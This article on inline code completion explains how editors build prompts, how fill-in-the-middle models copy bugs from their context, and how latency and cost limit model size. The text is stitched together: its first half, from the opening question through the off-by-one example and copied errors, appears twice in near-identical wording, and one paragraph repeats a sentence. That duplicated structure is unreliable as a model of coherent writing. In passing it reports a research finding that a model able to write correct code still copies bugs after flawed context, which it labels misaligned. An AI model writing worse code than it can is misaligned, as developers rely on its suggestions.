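# Speed, model size and error copying in inline code completion

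## What is inline code completion, and how can a model copy errors from its context?

Inline code completion is a code editor feature that suggests code at the cursor as a developer types. The suggestion usually appears as grey "ghost text", and the developer accepts it with one key, most often Tab. A language model writes the suggestion by continuing the code already in the editor. If that code contains a mistake, the model can repeat it in the suggestion. Microsoft warns users of this in the documentation for its code editor, VS Code, and tells them to check a suggestion before accepting it.

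Inline code completion is old by the standards of AI coding tools, but in *The road to better completions*, GitHub described it as the most widely used part of its coding assistant, Copilot, with millions of users.

### From keystroke to ghost text

When a developer types a character in VS Code with Copilot switched on, the Copilot extension first checks whether it can show a suggestion without a new model request. According to VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025), it checks whether the developer is typing out the suggestion already on screen, then whether a stored suggestion fits, then whether it can use the response still streaming from the previous keystroke's request. Only if all of these checks fail does it build a new prompt, the text that the model will read.

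The prompt contains more than the line at the cursor. An example prompt in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Microsoft's CodeAI and VS Code teams, 2026) contains snippets from recently viewed files, the whole of a short current file, a record of the latest edits, and the position of the cursor. *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025) describes how JetBrains, a maker of code editors, chooses snippets for its completion model. The software cuts nearby files into overlapping chunks and compares each chunk with the code around the cursor. A chunk's score is the number of distinct tokens (short pieces of text) that the two share, divided by the number of distinct tokens in either. The highest-scoring chunks go into the prompt. Files that the developer opened recently are also candidates.

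This score measures resemblance, not quality. If the project already contains a near-duplicate of the function being typed, that chunk is the most likely to reach the model, along with any bug in it, and the developer may not have it on screen. A chunk doesn't need to be a close match to be included. When GitHub (2023) tuned how Copilot uses open tabs, a very low threshold for including a match gave the best suggestions, and the extra context raised acceptance by a relative 5%.

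The model then generates a continuation, and the editor fixes the indentation and shows one line or several. The developer can accept all or part of the suggestion, dismiss it with Escape, or ignore it and keep typing. Accepted suggestions become ordinary code in the file and serve as context for the next request, so if the developer accepts a copied bug, it can appear twice in the next prompt.

### The model behind the suggestion

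A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or runs of symbols. Mellum has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that together determine which token the model predicts next. Mellum has 4 billion parameters, and "model size" below means the number of parameters.

Training starts by teaching the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. For Mellum, this stage used about 4 trillion tokens, mostly code.

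In plain next-token prediction, a model uses only the code before the cursor, but developers often work in the middle of a file. In *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) addressed this by rearranging the training data. They split documents at random into a prefix, a middle and a suffix, moved the middle to the end, and marked the joins with special tokens. The model still predicts from left to right, but it has both the prefix and the suffix in its context when it generates the middle. In use, the editor sends the code before the cursor, the code after it, and a marker that opens the missing part. The model then generates code until it produces an end token. In models of 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, rearranging half of the training data this way did not reduce ordinary left-to-right ability. Because the context now includes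 code after the cursor, a bug there can influence the suggestion, as can a bug before the cursor.

Post-training is any further training of a base model on chosen examples, user feedback or rewards. JetBrains trained Mellum first on realistic gaps, such as the body of a loop, and then on pairs of better and worse completions, as judged by another language model. Training a model to be a chat assistant, however, tends to make it worse at completion. GitHub found that chat models insert code in the wrong place, repeat the code before the cursor and overwrite the code after it. *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion* (2025) cites a benchmark result in which CodeGemma, a base model with 7 billion parameters, easily beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o at completing real code. Developers of completion tools therefore mainly adopt base models with fill-in-the-middle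 training, and may add their own post-training.

### Completions, next edits and agents

In the strict sense, an inline completion is text that the model adds at the cursor without changing any existing code. A next edit suggestion can delete or rewrite existing code, near the cursor or far from it. Copilot offers both, and according to Microsoft's teams, completion accounts for more than 70% of the opportunities for an edit.

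If there is a bug three lines above the cursor, a completion can at best avoid repeating it, while a next edit suggestion can fix it. VS Code's documentation shows Copilot using next edit suggestions to fix an inverted condition and a wrong logical operator.

Chat assistants and agents also have more time than inline completion, which has a few hundred milliseconds. A developer who asks for something in words expects to wait seconds for a chat reply and perhaps minutes for an agent. That leaves time to read more files, reason before writing and run the tests. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, a study of completion in code with a history of bugs, left reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 out of their main comparison because of completion's time limit, although those models did well.

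### Why prediction favours imitation

During training, the penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The total penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows all the preceding text in the training data, regardless of whether the code works.

Bugs are unlikely to be spread evenly through the training data. A file often has one main author, with that author's habits and misunderstandings, and programmers write new functions by pasting and adapting old ones. So a bug in one function makes a bug in the next more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 loop in 100 stops one item too early, but that 40 in 100 do so when the function just above has the same bug. The best predictor would give the bug a probability of 1% in a clean file and 40% in a file where the function just above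 has it. The 40% prediction is correct because the model is trained to predict the code that is likely to come next, including any bugs.

The suggestions a developer sees can change more abruptly than the model's probabilities. If the software always picks the most probable token, an incorrect token whose probability rises from 40% to 60% can go from never appearing to appearing every time.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, drew the same conclusion about Codex, the OpenAI model whose descendants first powered Copilot. They expected Codex to "complete confused code with confused code" whether or not it could write better code. They reported that it did write worse code after buggy examples, and that this effect grew with model size.

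Context imitation is when a model matches the quality and habits of the code in its prompt, good or bad. Developers often want this, because it is how suggestions pick up the project's naming style and preferred libraries. I doubt anyone would use a completion tool that ignored the surrounding code. VS Code's documentation advises keeping a small, correct example open in a related file for the model to follow.

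 A completion tool that ignored the surrounding code would be close to useless.

### An off-by-one loop

Here is a short Python file. The first function should add up a list of daily sales. The developer has just begun the second, and the block marks the cursor.

```python
def total_sales(sales):
    """Add up the sales of every day."""
    total = 0
    for i in range(len(sales) - 1):
        total += sales[i]
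    return total

def total_refunds(refunds):
    """Add up the refunds of every day."""
    total = 0
    ▌
```

The first function has an off-by-one error. Python's `range(n)` already stops at n − 1, so the extra `- 1` makes the loop skip the last day. The code runs without complaint and returns a number that is too low. One possible completion carries the error over:

```python
    for i in range(len(refunds) - 1):
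        total += refunds[i]
    return total
```

Another is correct:

```python
    for i in range(len(refunds)):
        total += refunds[i]
    return total
```

And another is wrong in a way that has nothing to do with the function above:

```python
    for i in range(len(refunds)):
        total = refunds[i]
    return total
```

For refunds of 5, 10 and 20, the correct version returns 35. The version with the stray `- 1` returns 15. The last version returns 20 because it replaces the total at each step instead of adding to it. An automatic test fails both wrong versions without distinguishing between them. The usual score in this field, pass@1, doesn't distinguish between them either, because it is the share of tasks for which a single generated solution passes the tests.

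### Copied, memorised and unrelated errors

Even the stray `- 1` may not have been copied, because off-by-one loops are common in public code and a model might write one here whatever code came before it. To test this, we can fix `total_sales`, leave everything else unchanged, and rerun the request, many times if the output varies. If the `- 1` becomes rarer, the flawed context caused the difference. This is error copying, which means reproducing in new code a specific error from the prompt. If the `- 1` is just as frequent, it came from training.

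Error copying also occurs outside completion. *Coding in a Bubble?* tested four models on adapting existing code to a new setting. The existing code contained bugs that showed only in the new setting.

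## What is inline code completion, and how can a model copy errors from its context?

Inline code completion is a code editor feature that proposes code at the cursor while a developer types. The proposal usually appears as grey "ghost text", and the developer accepts it with one key, most often Tab. GitHub, in *The road to better completions*, described the feature as the most widely used part of Copilot, its coding assistant. A language model writes the proposal by continuing the code already in the editor, so it can repeat a mistake in that code. Microsoft warns of this in the documentation for its code editor, VS Code, and tells users to check a suggestion before accepting it.

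### From keystroke to ghost text

When a developer types a character in VS Code with Copilot switched on, the Copilot extension tries to reuse an earlier suggestion before requesting a new one. According to VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025), it first checks whether the developer is typing out the suggestion already on screen, then whether a stored suggestion fits, and then whether a request from the previous keystroke is still streaming back a usable suggestion. Only if all three checks fail does it build a new prompt, the text that the model will read.

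The prompt includes more than the line at the cursor. An example in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Microsoft's CodeAI and VS Code teams, 2026) contains snippets from recently viewed files, the current file, a record of the latest edits, and the position of the cursor. *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025) describes one method of choosing snippets, used for the completion model of JetBrains, a maker of code editors. The software cuts nearby files and files the developer opened recently into overlapping chunks, then compares each chunk with the code around the cursor. A chunk's score is the number of distinct tokens (short pieces of text) it shares with that code, divided by the number of distinct tokens that occur in either. The highest-scoring chunks go into the prompt.

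This score is based on resemblance, regardless of quality. If the project already contains a near-duplicate of the function the developer is typing, that chunk is the most likely to reach the model, along with any bug in it, and the developer may not have it on screen. Chunks that aren't close matches can also be included. When GitHub (2023) tuned Copilot's use of open tabs, a very low bar for including a match gave the best suggestions, and the extra context raised acceptance by a relative 5%.

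The model then writes a continuation, which the editor cleans up and shows as one line or several. The developer can accept all or part of it, dismiss it with Escape, or ignore it and keep typing. An accepted suggestion becomes ordinary code in the file and serves as context for the next request, so if the model copied a bug, the next prompt can contain that bug twice.

### The model behind the suggestion

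A language model reads and writes tokens, which can be words, parts of words or runs of symbols. Mellum has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that together determine which token it predicts next. "Model size" means the number of parameters, and Mellum has 4 billion.

In the first stage of training, a model learns a single task, predicting the next token, from a very large body of text. The result is called a base model. For Mellum, this stage used about 4 trillion tokens, mostly code.

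Plain next-token prediction suits code editors badly because the model uses only the text before the cursor, while developers often work in the middle of a file. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) solved this in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* by rearranging the training data. They split documents at random into a prefix, a middle and a suffix, moved the middle to the end, and marked the boundaries with special tokens. The model still predicts from left to right, but it reaches the middle only after processing the text on both sides. The editor sends the code before the cursor, the code after it, and a marker that opens the missing part, and the model generates code until it produces an end token. Across models of 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, treating half of the data this way did not reduce ordinary left-to-right ability. However, because the context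 now includes code below the cursor, a bug there can influence the suggestion, just as a bug above it can.

Post-training is further training of a base model on chosen examples, user feedback or rewards. JetBrains first post-trained Mellum on realistic gaps, such as the body of a loop, and then on pairs of completions in which another language model had judged one better. Post-training a model to be a chat assistant, however, tends to make it worse at completion. GitHub found that chat models insert code in the wrong place, repeat the code before the cursor and overwrite the code after it. *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion* (2025) cites a benchmark result in which CodeGemma, a base model with 7 billion parameters, easily beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o at completing real code. Partly for this reason, completion tools mainly use base models with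 fill-in-the-middle training, to which a vendor may add its own post-training.

### Completions, next edits and agents

In the strict sense, an inline completion only adds text at the cursor and cannot change existing text. A next edit suggestion can propose deleting or rewriting existing code, near the cursor or far from it. Copilot offers both, and according to Microsoft's teams, completion accounts for more than 70% of the opportunities for an edit.

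If there is a bug three lines above the cursor, a completion can at best avoid repeating it. A next edit suggestion can fix the bug, and VS Code's documentation shows Copilot using such suggestions to correct an inverted condition and a wrong logical operator.

Inline completion differs from a request to a chat assistant or an agent mainly in the time available, which is only a few hundred milliseconds. A developer who makes a request in words expects to wait, for seconds in a chat and perhaps minutes for an agent, so the model has time to read more files, reason before writing and run the tests. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, a study of completion in code with a history of bugs, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) left reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 out of their main comparison because of the wait, although those models did well.

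### Why prediction favours imitation

During training, the penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The expected penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows the preceding text in the data, regardless of whether the code works.

Bugs are probably not spread evenly across the training data. A file often has one main author, whose habits and misunderstandings recur throughout it, and programmers write new functions by pasting and adapting old ones. So a bug in one function makes a bug in the next more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of loops stop one item too early when the function just above is correct, but 40% do when that function has the same bug. The best predictor would assign the bug those same probabilities. Its 40% prediction in the flawed file is not a malfunction,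 because the model was trained to predict the code programmers write, bugs included.

The completions a developer sees can change more abruptly than the model's probabilities. Suppose the model is choosing between a correct token and a wrong one, and the software always takes the more probable. If the wrong token's probability rises from 40% to 60%, it goes from never appearing to appearing every time.

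Codex is the OpenAI model whose descendants powered the early Copilot. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) expected it to "complete confused code with confused code" whether or not it could write better. They reported that Codex did write worse code after buggy examples, and that the difference grew with model size.

Context imitation means matching the quality and habits of the code in the prompt, good or bad. Developers often want this because it lets suggestions follow a project's naming style and use its preferred libraries. VS Code's documentation recommends keeping a small, correct example in a related open file for this purpose.

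### An off-by-one loop

Here is a short Python file. The first function should add up a list of daily sales. The developer has just begun the second, and the block marks the cursor.

```python
def total_sales(sales):
    """Add up the sales of every day."""
    total = 0
    for i in range(len(sales) - 1):
        total += sales[i]
    return total

def total_refunds(refunds):
    """Add up the refunds of every day."""
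    total = 0
    ▌
```

The first function has an off-by-one error. Python's `range(n)` already stops at n − 1, so the extra `- 1` makes the loop skip the last day. The code runs without complaint and leaves that day's sales out of the total. One possible completion carries the error over:

```python
    for i in range(len(refunds) - 1):
        total += refunds[i]
    return total
```

Another is correct:

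```python
    for i in range(len(refunds)):
        total += refunds[i]
    return total
```

And another is wrong in a way that has nothing to do with the function above:

```python
    for i in range(len(refunds)):
        total = refunds[i]
    return total
```

For refunds of 5, 10 and 20, the correct version returns 35. The version with the stray `- 1` returns 15. The last version returns 20 because it overwrites the total at each step instead of adding to it. Both wrong versions fail an automatic test, and they count equally as failures in the field's usual score, pass@1, which is the share of tasks for which a single generated solution passes the tests.

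### Copied, memorised and unrelated errors

The model could have written even the stray `- 1` without copying it, because off-by-one loops are common in public code. To test this, one can fix `total_sales`, change nothing else, and rerun the request, many times if the output varies. If the `- 1` becomes less frequent, the error in the context caused the difference. This is error copying, in which a model reproduces in new code a specific error from its prompt. If the `- 1` is just as frequent after the fix, it came from training.

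Models also copy errors in tasks other than completion. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) tested four models on adapting existing code to a new setting, using code with bugs caused by the mismatch between the code and the new setting. The models often overlooked the bugs and copied them into their output.

Tests for memorised errors use prompts that do not contain the bug. Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, found that Codex was up to twice as likely to produce a known one-statement bug, word for word, as the known correct code. Guo and colleagues took 546 bugs that programmers had made and later fixed in Java projects, gave each model the file up to the line before the bug, and looked at the next line it wrote. On average, 44% of the models' buggy lines were identical to the original bugs.

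An identical line suggests that the model memorised it, but doesn't prove it. In one of their cases, GPT-3.5 filled a variable called `iterator2` from the object `p1` instead of `p2`, just as the original programmer had. The model may have memorised the file, or the mistake may be easy to make at that spot. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) studied open models, including Mellum, so they could search a large public collection of code on which the models had been trained. The models reproduced buggy lines far more often than the fixes, and this tendency was stronger where the collection contained the bug, which is good evidence of memorisation. But where the collection held only one of the two versions, it was more often the fix, so exposure to exact lines probably explains only part of the preference for bugs.

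The remaining failures, such as the overwritten total in the example, have no particular source in the prompt or in a remembered bug. They should be rare on a task this easy, but a small model may well fail at a harder one, such as finding the smallest set of refunds that adds up to a given amount, even in a file without bugs. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that all models produce buggy code to some extent, and listed model size among the factors that matter. Chen and colleagues distinguished incompetent systems, which cannot do a task, from misaligned ones, which can do it but do something else. By this definition, a model that writes the correct loop after a clean function and the broken loop after a flawed one is misaligned.

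Memorised errors and hard tasks lower pass rates after both clean and flawed context, so comparing the two rates removes much of their effect. The difference is called the correctness gap. It includes more than error copying, because a flawed function may also lead the model to write sloppier code in general, or just confuse it. Either could produce more overwritten totals as well as more stray `- 1`s. Counting copies therefore requires checking the new code for the particular error.

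Total failures are an even worse guide to error copying when the models differ in size. A small model can fail often but seldom copy errors, while a large model that makes few errors of its own may get most of its remaining errors from its context. Vendors have mostly kept completion models small for speed, while the Codex result tied a larger correctness gap to larger models. Are deployed completion models among the most prone to copying errors, and what should developers expect as those models grow?

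## How does the need for speed limit the size of a completion model?

A larger model takes longer to answer because it does more arithmetic for each token of the prompt and moves more data for each token of the suggestion. On a single Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, a model with 7 billion parameters needs roughly 120 milliseconds (ms) for a short completion, and a model with 70 billion needs about 1.2 seconds. The smaller model can answer during a pause in a developer's typing, but the larger one is usually too slow. A vendor can cut much of that time by spreading a model over several chips. The size of a cloud model is therefore limited largely by how much the vendor will spend, while the size of a model on a laptop is limited by speed.

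### Where the time goes

The latency budget is the time allowed between a keystroke and the display of a suggestion. The editor may first wait for a short pause in typing so that it doesn't send a request for every letter. It then collects context and sends the prompt over the network to a server, where the request may queue behind others. The model processes the prompt (prefill), then generates the suggestion token by token (decode). Finally, the editor checks the result and displays it.

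Only prefill and decode depend directly on the model's size, but every other step leaves less time for them. As an invented example, suppose a tool has 300 ms in total. If the typing pause takes 50 ms, context 20 ms, the network 50 ms, the queue 20 ms, and checks and display 10 ms, then 150 ms remain for prefill and decode.

Any of these steps can affect speed more than the model does. JetBrains scores context by counting shared tokens partly because this takes much less computation than comparing snippets with a second neural network. *SynConfRoute* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) reports that checking the syntax of a completion takes under 1 ms for Python but about 150 ms for C++, which in the example would use up all the time left for the model. Heavy load can add even more time. Pavlichenko and colleagues report that JetBrains' servers typically take 400 ms per request but 700 ms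 at peak times, a 300 ms increase with no change in the model.

Some systems also call more than one model. Before Microsoft merged Copilot's completion and next edit models, a single trigger could set off up to four sequential model calls before Copilot showed anything, according to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*.

### How fast is fast enough?

The oldest response-time target here is 100 ms. *Sequence Model Design for Code Completion in the Modern IDE* (Aye and Kaiser, 2020) took it from user-interface research, which found that people perceive a response within that time as instantaneous. Aye and Kaiser were designing the older kind of completion, a ranked list of possible next words, to run on the developer's own machine. They pointed out that the threshold limits the size of the model, the processing before and after it, and the number of predictions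 per request.

Aye and Kaiser considered a model that builds words from fragments and must find the 56 most probable words, each made of two fragments and an end marker. Even under favourable assumptions, it needs 28 separate predictions, which leaves 3.57 ms for each. They judged this infeasible for the large models of the time and designed a model that predicts a whole word at once. Today's tools usually show one suggestion instead of a list, but they still make one prediction per token, so a long suggestion also requires many predictions in a short time.

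By 2026 the usual latency figure had become 200 ms. Thangarajah and colleagues describe it as the target of production systems and cite two sources, but neither establishes it. Jakob Nielsen's 1994 textbook *Usability Engineering* gives limits of 0.1 seconds for a response that feels instantaneous and 1 second for one that leaves the user's train of thought intact. *Full Line Code Completion* (Semenkin, Bibaev and colleagues, 2024) reports that JetBrains' on-device completion took an average of 150 ms from request to display, but that measurement of one product doesn't show that 250 ms would have been too slow.

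JetBrains gave its cloud model more time, aiming to answer 90% of requests within 500 ms. The service typically takes 400 ms, twice the supposed limit of 200 ms, yet it has hundreds of thousands of users. So 200 ms is better understood as a convention than as the point where completion stops being useful.

Typing speed is a more concrete reason for suggestions to arrive quickly. At 60 words a minute, with five characters to a word, a developer presses a key every 200 ms on average. In CodeCompose, Meta's internal completion tool, any new keystroke or cursor movement cancels the pending suggestion, so a late suggestion often never appears. *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (Dunay, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) therefore tracks the "display rate", the share of suggestions that developers get to see. Copilot reduces the problem by reusing responses already on their way, but it can't use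 a suggestion that the next keystroke contradicts.

When developers pause, a slow suggestion can still arrive in time. CodeCompose could take more than 2 seconds to produce a multi-line suggestion. Meta made these suggestions 2.5 times faster and added a small spinner at the cursor so developers would know to wait. Multi-line suggestions made up 16% of those displayed but 42% of all accepted characters. A single deadline for every completion would have excluded some of the tool's most useful output.

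### The arithmetic of prefill and decode

Two short formulas give a rough idea of how long a model must take.

During prefill, the model multiplies almost every parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, once for each token. That makes two operations per parameter per token. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process them side by side, and its arithmetic speed sets the pace:

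**prefill time ≈ 2 × parameters × prompt tokens ÷ usable operations per second**

Decode can't work in parallel in this way, because each new token depends on the one before it. For every token, the chip has to move all the weights it uses (the stored parameters) from memory to its arithmetic units, only to perform about two operations with each. Moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic, so memory bandwidth sets the pace:

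**decode time per token ≥ bytes of active weights ÷ memory bandwidth**

"Active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A dense model uses all of them.

Nvidia lists the SXM version of the H100 with 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, and a peak of about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second for dense calculations. Software rarely reaches the peak, so this estimate assumes half of it, or about 1,000 trillion. It also assumes a prompt of 4,000 tokens, a suggestion of 30 tokens, and a dense model with 7 billion parameters stored at 8 bits, or one byte, each.

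Prefill takes 2 × 7 billion × 4,000 = 56 trillion operations, or 56 ms. Decoding each token moves 7 GB, which takes 2.1 ms, so 30 tokens take 63 ms. The total is 119 ms. With 70 billion parameters, both steps take ten times as long, with 560 ms for prefill and 627 ms for decode, or nearly 1.2 seconds in total. The weights alone would fill 70 of the chip's 80 GB.

This estimate assumes that a laptop's processor performs 1 trillion usable operations per second and has a memory bandwidth of 100 GB per second. These are round numbers for a recent machine that doesn't use its graphics chip, and real laptops range from several times slower to several times faster.

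| Model, at 8 bits | Hardware | Prefill, 4,000 tokens | Decode, 30 tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | One H100 | 56 ms | 63 ms | 119 ms |
| 70 billion | One H100 | 560 ms | 627 ms | 1,187 ms |
| 100 million | Laptop processor | 800 ms | 30 ms | 830 ms |
| 4 billion | Laptop processor | 32 s | 1.2 s | 33 s |

On the H100, each billion parameters adds about 17 ms. The 150 ms left over in the hypothetical budget would allow a dense model of just under 9 billion parameters, and 500 ms would allow one of about 29 billion. On the laptop, even a model with 100 million parameters is too slow if it has to read the whole prompt from scratch.

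These figures are optimistic because they leave out the time software spends starting each step, as well as attention, in which the model relates tokens to one another. Attention adds a little under a tenth to prefill for a typical 7-billion-parameter model at this prompt length. On the other hand, storing weights at 4 bits halves the data decode has to move, and newer chips are faster. Nvidia's B200, with a bandwidth of about 8 terabytes per second and a little over twice the H100's arithmetic speed, would raise the limit from 9 billion parameters to about 20 billion.

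### What caching the prompt changes

Two requests a second apart usually have almost the same prompt. During prefill, the model computes intermediate results for each token, and a server that stores these results can reuse them for the next request. It can reuse them only up to the first token that differs, because each token's results depend on the tokens before it.

The order of the prompt affects speed. Microsoft's teams put the cursor's position at the very end of the prompt for Copilot's current model because the cursor moves with nearly every keystroke. A marker in the middle of the file would make the stored results useless for all the code below it.

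If 3,900 of the 4,000 tokens are already in the cache, prefill takes little more than the time the chip needs to read the weights once, which is about 2 ms for the 7-billion-parameter model and 21 ms for the 70-billion one. The totals fall by roughly half, to about 65 ms and 650 ms, but decode takes as long as before and the larger model is still ten times slower.

On a laptop, where prefill takes nearly all the time, the gain is far greater. JetBrains' on-device model for Python has 100 million parameters and reads at most 1,536 tokens. On the assumed laptop, prefill for a full prompt would take about 310 ms, twice the product's measured average for the entire process. Semenkin and colleagues found that processing the context took 3 to 10 times as long as generating the suggestion. They therefore fill only half of the context window at first, so that the developer can type more code before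 the prompt has to be processed from scratch. The plugin could use its cache in more than 90% of completions, but the model sometimes receives less of the file than it could.

A cache also takes up memory, and a server needs one for every active developer. JetBrains' cloud model, Mellum, has 30 layers, each of which stores two lists of 3,072 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the cache for a 4,000-token prompt takes up about 1.5 GB. An 80 GB chip that also holds the model's 8 GB of 16-bit weights has room for fewer than 50 such caches. Some newer models store less per token, but a larger model generally leaves less space for caches. Its server therefore has to discard them sooner and repeat the prefill.

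### How measured speeds compare

Thangarajah and colleagues timed 23 code models with 0.5 to 16 billion parameters on a single 80 GB accelerator. Eleven took less than 0.2 seconds. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the 1.5-billion-parameter model took 0.16 seconds, the 3-billion model took 0.15, and the 7-billion model took 0.19.

A model twice the size was thus no slower at the bottom of this range, which the formulas alone wouldn't predict. The test conditions explain much of this, since the weights were stored at about 4 bits, the tasks were single missing lines in short functions, and the answers averaged only 8 to 12 tokens. On a chip as fast as an H100, moving the weights of the 7-billion-parameter model for ten tokens would take 10 to 15 ms. Most of the 190 ms must have gone elsewhere, probably to fixed overhead in the serving software. For short completions, a vendor therefore gains little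 speed by going below 3 billion parameters. The timings are a weaker guide to speed in a real editor, where prompts are much longer and requests compete for the same chip.

The larger models in the study ran on eight accelerators. A dense Qwen model with 32 billion parameters took 0.70 seconds, while a mixture-of-experts model with 480 billion took 0.17. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the larger model's speed to its using only some of its parameters for each token. But it uses 35 billion per token, slightly more than the dense model has in total, so by the decode formula the two should be about equally fast. Differences in answer length or serving setup may explain the gap. Still, the result shows that a very large model can answer in time if it has enough hardware.

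The need for speed limits model size much more on ordinary processors. JetBrains published compressed versions of Mellum for developers who can't send code to a server. Pavlichenko and colleagues report that these versions take up to 3 seconds without a graphics chip, even on the latest hardware, which they call unacceptable for interactive completion. This time is far below the 33 seconds in the table, but it fits the formulas if the prompt was short or mostly cached. On the assumed laptop, reading 200 new tokens would take 1.6 seconds and writing 30 tokens would take 1.2 seconds.

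With its 100-million-parameter model, JetBrains got the time from request to display down to 50 ms on an Apple M2 Max, a high-end laptop chip. Memory also constrained the design, because the company's editor teams allowed the feature to use roughly 20–40% as much memory as the editor itself. Storing the weights at 4 bits cut the model from almost 400 megabytes to slightly more than 100.

### What delay does to use

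The best evidence on whether developers use completion less when it is slower comes from a Copilot experiment on speculative decoding. In speculative decoding, the model checks a guessed stretch of text in one pass instead of writing it token by token, which saves time when the guess is right. Copilot's editor extension supplies a guess at how the response will begin. Microsoft's teams randomly assigned some users to an older guess that suited the new model less well, and kept the model and other settings the same.

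Average time to display rose by 11.44%. The number of suggestions shown per user fell by 8.40% and the number accepted by 7.87%, so developers accepted about the same share of the suggestions they saw. The fall in suggestions shown is what one would expect if keystrokes cancel late suggestions. The share of users who accepted a suggestion on at least two different days also fell, by 3.09%. The amount of accepted code that remained in the file after 30 seconds fell by an estimated 2.72%, but this could have been due to chance.

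The experiment nearly isolates the effect of delay, because speculative decoding should change when the text arrives but not its content. But the average response in the slower group was 12.67% shorter in tokens, so the two groups can't have received quite the same mix of responses. The report gives only relative changes in display time. If the usual wait was 500 ms, the slower group waited 57 ms longer, which would be a small delay for an 8% loss.

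Another Copilot experiment seems to point the other way. When the extension already has a suggestion stored, it waits 200 ms before showing it, so that text doesn't suddenly appear while someone is typing. Removing this wait cut average time to display by 8.90% but brought no significant gain in acceptance. The estimated change in acceptance was a fall of 4.66%, give or take 11.87 percentage points, which is compatible with a gain of up to about 7%. Microsoft kept the delay.

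The two experiments changed different kinds of waiting. With the older guess, developers waited for a suggestion that didn't exist yet and could arrive too late or not at all. In the cache experiment, the suggestion was already stored, and the extension delayed showing it for a fixed time. That experiment also used an earlier version of the model, and its results were much less precise. It is weak evidence that speed doesn't matter, and it is barely relevant to model size because a bigger model would lengthen the wait only for new suggestions.

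Delaying suggestions on purpose may even help. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) describes a tool whose developers accepted 4.9% of suggestions shown without added delay, 15.4% with fixed delays, and 18.6% with delays that adapted to the developer's behaviour. These were successive phases of a rollout, not randomised groups, so something else may have changed between them. The phases had 5,460, 1,225 and 1,032 suggestions respectively. A higher rate also doesn't necessarily mean more accepted code, because a tool can raise its rate by dropping suggestions that nobody was going to accept. Still, a threefold rise is large. JetBrains has another reason to delay, which is that a developer pressing Tab to indent can accidentally accept a suggestion that has just appeared.

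Speed is still an advantage. A tool can hold a fast model's completion until a good moment to show it, but a slow model may not have finished by then.

The way a suggestion appears can matter as much as these delays. Copilot shows the first relevant part of a completion as soon as it arrives and then reveals the rest. When Microsoft's teams switched this off for some users, accepted suggestions fell by 10.22%, even though the average time to display hardly changed. Because developers can start reading before the model finishes a long suggestion, a larger model can take somewhat longer in decode, but not in prefill.

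### Is the real limit latency or cost?

The 1.2 seconds for the 70-billion-parameter model assumed a single H100. A vendor can instead divide the model among eight, so that each chip holds an eighth of the weights and does an eighth of the arithmetic. In the ideal case, the time falls to about 0.15 seconds, close to that of the 7-billion-parameter model on one chip. Communication between the chips adds to this, but Thangarajah and colleagues measured 0.17 seconds for a 480-billion-parameter model on eight accelerators, which suggests that the idea works in practice, at least for short prompts. Latency therefore doesn't rule out large models in the cloud, but it means they need more hardware at once.

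That hardware is expensive because completion runs so often. A developer sends a chat message now and then, but nearly every pause in typing can trigger a completion. A very popular tool might receive 300 million requests a day (an assumed figure). A server can lower the cost of decode by batching, which means reading the weights once to compute the next token for many requests. It can't share the arithmetic of prefill in the same way, because each developer's prompt is different.

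With 4,000 uncached tokens per request, prefill would keep about 190 H100s continuously busy for the 7-billion-parameter model and about 1,900 for the 70-billion-parameter model. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, the smaller model would cost about $5 million a year and the larger about $51 million, excluding decode and spare capacity for busy hours. If nine-tenths of every prompt came from a cache, both costs would fall by a factor of ten, but the larger model would still cost about ten times as much as the smaller one.

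Reducing cost can also increase latency. Bigger batches make each request cheaper, but each one takes longer because the requests share the chip. In a load test with 16 simulated clients sending requests continuously, one of Copilot's models took an average of 577 to 724 ms to return a full response, depending on the guess it received for speculative decoding. A vendor could shorten such times by running more copies of the model with fewer users on each, but that costs more.

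Vendors' own accounts mention both speed and cost. Pavlichenko and colleagues list low latency and a model small enough for cost-efficient chips as separate requirements for Mellum. They concede that a larger model might have scored better on their benchmarks, but say they kept Mellum small for speed. In the cloud, I think cost limits model size more than speed does, because vendors can pay for more speed, up to a point. The cost limit is also more likely to ease, as chips get cheaper and caching improves.

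For now, though, a vendor has to pay for many suggestions that users don't use. Users of JetBrains' cloud completion accept only about a third of the suggestions they see, and the servers also process requests that a keystroke cancels before anything appears. With a model ten times the size, each unused suggestion would cost about ten times as much.

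## Which models do vendors run for inline completion, and how large are they?

JetBrains and Zed, which make code editors, publish the sizes of their completion models, which have 100 million, 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. GitHub and Cursor have described how they train their models, but not how large they are. So the common belief that completion models are small is based on published figures for some products, but mostly on inference for the others, including Copilot.

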